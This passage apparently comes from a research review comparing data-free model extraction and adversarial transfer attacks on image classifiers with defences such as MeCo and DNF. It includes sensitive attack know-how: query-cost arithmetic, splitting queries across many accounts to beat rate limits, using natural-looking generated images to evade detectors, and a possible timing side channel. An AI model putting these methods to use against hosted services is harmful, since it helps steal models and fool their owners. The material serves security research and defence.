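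This would explain why DFTA and IDEAL had the two lowest untargeted rates on CIFAR-10's ResNet-34 while DFME and DisGUIDE did well. But Yang and colleagues give these learning rates for their own method, and may have used different ones for the other methods. DFTA's apparent collapse on Tiny-ImageNet is another sign that its settings didn't suit the rerun.

DFME's results, by contrast, agree between papers. Its untargeted BIM examples succeeded 97.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 both in Zhang and colleagues' rerun with 4 million queries and in Yang and colleagues' with 8 million. So the newer comparison doesn't seem to understate the success of every older attack. To find out which settings matter for DFTA, one could run it with its original substitute and learning rates, then change them one at a time to those used in the rerun.

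### Reruns of IDEAL

Zhang, Chen and Lyu reported IDEAL's accuracy but not its success rates. Their copy of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 68.82% accuracy after 250,000 queries. Yang and colleagues reran IDEAL against the same type of target and reported success rates of 64.12% for untargeted PGD and 31.81% for targeted PGD, but no accuracy, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. Because accuracy and success rate are only loosely related, a copy with 68.82% accuracy could have produced those success rates.

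The rerun by Pei and colleagues measures accuracy, and it suggests a real gap from the published results. After 20,000 hard-label queries on MNIST, their IDEAL copy reached 58.82%, whereas Zhang, Chen and Lyu report about 96% after 25,000 for two of their three MNIST targets. The 5,000 extra queries are unlikely to explain a 37-point difference. On CIFAR-10, Pei and colleagues got 33.88% after 50,000 queries. The nearest published figure is 63.77% after 200,000, so the smaller budget could explain much of that difference.

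The way researchers count queries may matter more here than it did for DFTA, because these budgets are so small. At 20,000 queries, a copy's accuracy may still be rising quickly, so even a modest difference in counting could change the result. To make the comparison fair, Rosenthal and colleagues adjusted IDEAL's query budget before rerunning it in the CaBaGE paper.

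## Query cost, hosted services and defended targets

Queries cost researchers almost nothing when the target runs on their own computers. A hosted service can charge for queries and limit them, and its owner can alter the answers to make a substitute less accurate. An attacker therefore has to decide whether training a substitute is worth the queries, since attacking each image directly also works.

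### When a copy becomes cheaper than direct attacks

If training a substitute takes $Q$ queries and a direct attack takes $q$ per image, the substitute saves queries only when the attacker wants to alter more than $N = Q/q$ images.

Zhou and colleagues counted the queries for DaST and for a direct attack on a digit classifier hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. With hard labels, DaST used 20 million queries in training, and 98.35% of its BIM examples then fooled the target. The Boundary attack, a direct attack that also needs only hard labels, used 670.54 queries per image and always succeeded, changing the images by almost the same amount. DaST therefore uses fewer queries in total only when attacking more than about 29,800 images, roughly three times the size of the MNIST test set.

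Zhang and colleagues report that DFTA needed 9,200 queries on the same kind of target, which lowers the break-even point to about 14 images. The table shows the same calculation for other attacks. Its last column is based on 500 queries per image, the upper figure for the newer SurFree attack.

| Attack | Training queries | Break-even at 671 queries per image | Break-even at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
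| DaST on Azure, hard labels | 20 million | 29,800 | 40,000 |
| DaST on Azure, soft labels | 2 million | 2,980 | 4,000 |
| DFTA on Azure | 9,200 | 14 | 18 |
| MAZE, default budget | 30 million | 44,700 | 60,000 |
| Stable Diffusion images, CIFAR-10 | 150,000 | 220 | 300 |

The last two rows are rough, because the number of queries a direct attack needs depends on the target. The DFTA paper also says that its attack used 0.46% as many queries as DaST. That is correct for DaST's 2 million soft-label queries, but the figure for hard labels is 0.046%.

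If a thousand queries cost one dollar, DaST's hard-label attack would cost $20,000, DFTA's about $9, and a direct attack about 67 cents per image. Price would rule out DaST's attack for most purposes, but not DFTA's.

These totals omit some of the queries an attacker would need. Published budgets usually exclude tuning runs, and an attacker who uses the target to choose between versions of an unstable copy needs more queries. DFTA's figure of 9,200 queries is the point at which its success rate reached 100%, which an attacker could discover only by using additional queries to test finished adversarial examples on the target.

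DFTA's query count may also be too low, because the paper is inconsistent about queries per epoch. If the 9,200 queries cover only one batch in ten and omit the second query per image that one of the losses requires, the true total is about 184,000 and the break-even point is about 275 images.

The Stable Diffusion attack moves some of the cost from queries to image generation. In their 5,000-query experiment, Shi and colleagues generated 40 images for every one they sent to the target. An attacker who pays for image generation might spend more on that than on queries.

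### Two tests on an Azure tutorial model

Zhou and colleagues took the example MNIST model from an Azure tutorial, put it online as a web service and attacked it without knowing its architecture or how it had been trained. The model classified 91.93% of the test images correctly. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with a network trained on the real MNIST images for comparison.

| Attack | Trained on real data | DaST, soft labels | DaST, hard labels |
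|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 77.96 | 96.83 | 98.21 |
| BIM, untargeted | 66.25 | 96.42 | 98.35 |
| PGD, untargeted | 59.23 | 90.63 | 96.97 |
| FGSM, targeted | 13.52 | 32.00 | 43.99 |
| BIM, targeted | 19.31 | 50.21 | 71.15 |
| PGD, targeted | 19.31 | 45.66 | 65.91 |

Hard labels did better than soft labels in every row, and they also gave a more accurate substitute (90.75% against 79.35%). Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the soft-label substitute received more information about a very simple target, but they didn't test that explanation. It isn't an obvious one, because the generator makes new images at every step and the substitute has no fixed set to memorise, although it could still overfit to the generator's style of image. In their own experiment on a local MNIST network, soft labels did much better. DaST's results also vary from run to run, and that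 alone may explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on a version of the Azure model with 91.80% accuracy. With 10,000 queries, DFTA's BIM examples succeeded 100% of the time with either kind of label. Rival methods also did well, with DaST reaching 74.16% with hard labels. The Azure model was evidently much easier to attack than the researchers' own MNIST network, on which DaST had reached only 27.45% with twice as many queries.

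The likely reason is that the model was a logistic regression, not a neural network. Microsoft (2024) describes the MNIST example in one Azure tutorial as a regression model built with scikit-learn. The code in Microsoft's *教程:使用示例 Jupyter Notebook 训练和部署图像分类模型*, a tutorial on training and deploying an image classifier, fits a logistic regression. Neither attack paper names its tutorial, but an accuracy of about 92% is typical of logistic regression on MNIST.

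Logistic regression gives each digit a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels:

$$v_i(x) = w_i\cdot x + b_i, \qquad \nabla_x (v_j - v_i) = w_j - w_i$$

The gradient on the right is the same for every image, unlike a neural network's, so an attacker who finds the direction that turns a 3 into an 8 can reuse it on every 3. The model has only 7,850 parameters (784 weights and one constant for each of ten digits). Each soft-label reply contains nine independent probabilities, so in principle about 870 unrounded replies would determine all the parameters. Kariyappa and colleagues mention an earlier attack that recovered small single-layer networks this way, by solving equations. If the Azure target was a logistic regression, even DFTA's 9,200 queries were far more than an attacker needed.

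The Azure tests show that the attacks work through a web interface on a model of unknown design. They provide little evidence about commercial photo classifiers, and the researchers had set up the service themselves, so no owner was trying to stop them. Shi and colleagues name Google's Vision AI as an example of an exposed service, but they attacked only classifiers trained on standard research datasets.

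### Withholding, blurring and rationing the answers

An owner's simplest defence is to return only labels instead of probabilities. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that this would make MAZE harder, though not necessarily impossible. They also note that honest customers may need the probabilities for later processing. A model that returns only labels is still open to attacks designed for hard labels.

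Wang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training*, measured how much several defences reduce a copy's accuracy. Luan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Neural Fortresses*, added a newer defence to the comparison. The target was a ResNet-34 and the copy was a ResNet-18. The DFME attack received soft labels, with 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 200 million for CIFAR-100. The DFMS-HL attack, which starts from borrowed or drawn images, received hard labels, with 8 million and 10 million queries respectively. Accuracies are given in percent.

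| Defence | DFME copy, CIFAR-10 | DFMS-HL copy, CIFAR-10 | Target, CIFAR-10 | DFME copy, CIFAR-100 | DFMS-HL copy, CIFAR-100 | Target, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.36 | 84.67 | 94.91 | 58.72 | 72.57 | 76.71 |
| Random noise | 84.28 | 84.02 | 93.98 | 41.69 | 72.43 | 75.23 |
| P-poison | 78.06 | 84.06 | 94.58 | 38.72 | 71.83 | 75.42 |
| GRAD | 79.33 | 84.28 | 94.65 | 39.07 | 71.89 | 75.60 |
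| MeCo | 51.68 | 76.86 | 94.17 | 29.57 | 59.30 | 75.36 |
| DNF | 53.91 | 76.51 | 94.34 | 18.03 | 52.98 | 78.73 |

The top row shows that an owner gains little by withholding probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the copy trained on hard labels was less than three points worse than the one trained on probabilities, and on CIFAR-100 it was much better.

The next three defences alter the probabilities before returning them. One adds random noise, while P-poison and GRAD calculate changes meant to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. Each could change the probabilities by a total of up to 1.0, which is enough to turn (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). A customer who relies on the probabilities could therefore be badly misled even if the top class is usually right. P-poison and GRAD lowered the accuracy of DFME's CIFAR-10 copy by eight or nine points. Against DFMS-HL, which uses only the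 top class, none of the three lowered the copy's accuracy by even one point on either dataset.

Kariyappa and colleagues note that an attacker can get around a rate limit by splitting the queries between many accounts, and that a strict limit also restricts honest customers. With a limit of 10,000 queries a day, an attack that needs 20 million queries would take more than five years from one account, or one day from 2,000 accounts. The same limit wouldn't stop an attack that needs only 9,200 queries, so rate limits work best against the attacks that are already the most expensive.

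### Spotting unnatural queries

Generators that seek disagreement often produce meaningless patterns, so the target's owner could try to detect such images and refuse to answer or give false answers. Repeated, nearly identical queries are another sign of an attack. A direct attack sends hundreds of versions of one picture, but Zhou and colleagues point out that DaST sends a different image every time, which makes its queries harder to track. MAZE lacks this advantage because it estimates gradients by making tiny changes to images. In each iteration, 1,408 of its 2,048 queries belong to groups of eleven nearly identical images.

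Both defence papers express doubts about detection, because attackers can change the kind of images they send. Better generators make this easier. Kariyappa and colleagues found that with 100 real images, MAZE-PD produced pictures that resembled garments, traffic signs and cars, with a clear foreground and background. Pictures from Stable Diffusion look even more natural. A detector that checks for noise would probably accept them, and one strict enough to reject them might also reject many customers' photographs.

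### MeCo: a target that answers unfamiliar images unreliably

Wang, Shen and colleagues' own defence, MeCo, adds a perturbation to each image before classifying it, without trying to decide which queries are hostile. A small network makes the perturbation $h_\omega(x,\epsilon)$ from the image $x$ and random numbers $\epsilon$. The perturbation is meant to barely affect ordinary photographs but change the answers to synthetic images.

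The owner trains the target and the small network together:

$$\min_{\theta,\omega}\,\max_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[L(\theta, x+h_\omega(x,\epsilon), y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\lVert T(x+h_\omega(x,\epsilon)) - T(x)\rVert_1$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss, $\theta$ the target's weights and $\mu_0$ the distribution of its training images. The inner step searches for a distribution $\mu$ on which the target does worse, while the KL term keeps $\mu$ close to $\mu_0$. In practice, the owner moves each batch of training images two small steps towards higher loss. The outer step then trains both networks to classify the moved images correctly and to keep the probabilities close to what they would be without the perturbation. Training for the worst distribution near the data is called distributionally robust optimisation.

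The printed objective doesn't involve synthetic images or reward a large or random perturbation. Setting $h$ to zero would make the last term vanish and leave the target undefended. Anyone rebuilding MeCo needs some other way to keep the perturbation from shrinking.

A random perturbation does the most damage to gradient estimates. MeCo adds a different perturbation to each of the two images that DFME compares. For one of the target's probabilities, the slope measured along a direction $u$ becomes

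$$\frac{T_i(x+\varepsilon u+v_1)-T_i(x+v_2)}{\varepsilon} \approx u\cdot\nabla T_i + \frac{(v_1-v_2)\cdot\nabla T_i}{\varepsilon}$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two perturbations. With DFME's $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, a difference of only 0.01 along the gradient makes the second term ten times the gradient's length. The useful first term is typically about 0.018 times that length on a CIFAR-10 image, so the error is more than 500 times as large.

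MeCo lowered the accuracy of DFME's CIFAR-10 copy by almost 36 points and the target's own accuracy by less than one. It changed the target's probabilities by an average total of 0.099 on CIFAR-10 and 0.312 on CIFAR-100, much less than the 1.0 allowed to the noise-based defences. It also answered 17 to 172 times faster than the defences that calculate a misleading change for every query. The results against MAZE are weaker evidence, because that attack reached only 45.17% on CIFAR-10 without any defence, about half its published accuracy.

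The 36-point drop overstates the protection because an attacker can switch methods. DFMS-HL still made a copy with 76.86% accuracy from the same defended target, ten points below the best copy of the undefended target. On CIFAR-100, the best copy's accuracy fell by 13 points.

Wang, Shen and colleagues also tried attacks adapted to MeCo. In one, the attacker added a learned random perturbation to the queries, and the copy's accuracy fell from 51.68% to 25.79%. In another, the attacker ignored the probabilities and gave DFME only hard labels, and accuracy was 41.23%. Both did worse than unmodified DFME, so they aren't severe tests. A more natural response to random answers is to send each image several times and average the probabilities, or take a majority vote on the labels. Ten repeats would cut the random error to about a third but require ten times as many queries. Averaging wouldn't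 remove errors that MeCo's perturbation causes consistently.

### Early exits and other successors

In DNF, a defence by Luan and colleagues, the owner freezes the trained target network and adds small classifiers at different depths. For each image, the network stops at the first classifier whose top probability reaches a set threshold and returns that classifier's answer. The classifiers at early layers are often wrong because those layers have extracted little meaning from the image.

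The owner trains the added classifiers to be unsure about real training images until the last exit, but confident about unfamiliar images at earlier exits. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a photograph might get (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) at the first exit and continue to a deeper one. A synthetic image might get (0.05, 0.93, 0.02) and exit there with a confident but meaningless answer. Further terms in the loss weaken the link between internal features and the labels of unfamiliar images.

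The separation is only partial. In one analysis, 54.93% of the attacker's images left at the first exit, and some reached later ones. DNF was still better than MeCo on CIFAR-100, where it lowered the accuracy of the best copy by almost 20 points. On CIFAR-10 with hard labels, the two were about equal. For honest users, accuracy fell by about half a point on CIFAR-10 and rose by two points on CIFAR-100, and the service ran about twice as fast.

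That speed could help an attacker, since an answer from an early exit should arrive sooner. If network delays don't hide the difference, the attacker could discard the fast answers and train on the slow ones. Luan and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks, neither of which uses timing. Both give the attacker's copy the same entropy loss as the target, and one also gives it the same early-exit design. The researchers report that DNF remained effective against both.

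Other successors change different parts of the target. *Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction* (Wang et al., 2024) perturbs the target's weights instead of its input, which changes its predictions a lot on simulated unfamiliar images but only slightly on the training data. *MISLEADER* uses an ensemble of distilled models.

Defences that depend on unfamiliar queries should weaken when the attacker sends real photographs, and Wang, Shen and colleagues acknowledge this about MeCo. Luan and colleagues tested MeCo on a classifier of 200 bird species, using 23,000 photographs from Caltech256, a general collection of objects, as queries. With soft labels, the copy reached 55.49% accuracy against the undefended target and 51.32% against MeCo. P-poison and GRAD, which MeCo had beaten on synthetic images, held the copy to about 25%, and DNF held it to 15.32%. With hard labels,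 only DNF made much difference, lowering accuracy from 31.29% to 16.01%. The comparison doesn't include Stable Diffusion images, which would show the target's own classes and so should be harder to separate from customers' images than the Caltech256 photographs.

### What the defences leave untested

Both papers judge a defence by the accuracy of the copy, which is a poor predictor of how well the copy's adversarial examples transfer to the target. A copy with 52% accuracy might therefore still produce adversarial examples that fool the defended target.

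MeCo and DNF also interfere least when the attacker sends the finished image, because it is a real photograph with small changes and so is close to the images that both defences are trained to answer normally. MeCo's random perturbation might disrupt some carefully chosen changes, but the attacker can resend an image that fails. Researchers could measure the protection by making PGD examples on copies of defended and undefended targets, then comparing how many fool the target that each copy imitates.

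Adversarial training protects the target at that later stage, but honest users lose more accuracy. The robust CIFAR-10 target in the robustness-stealing experiment was about 12 points less accurate on ordinary images than the targets that MeCo and DNF protect.
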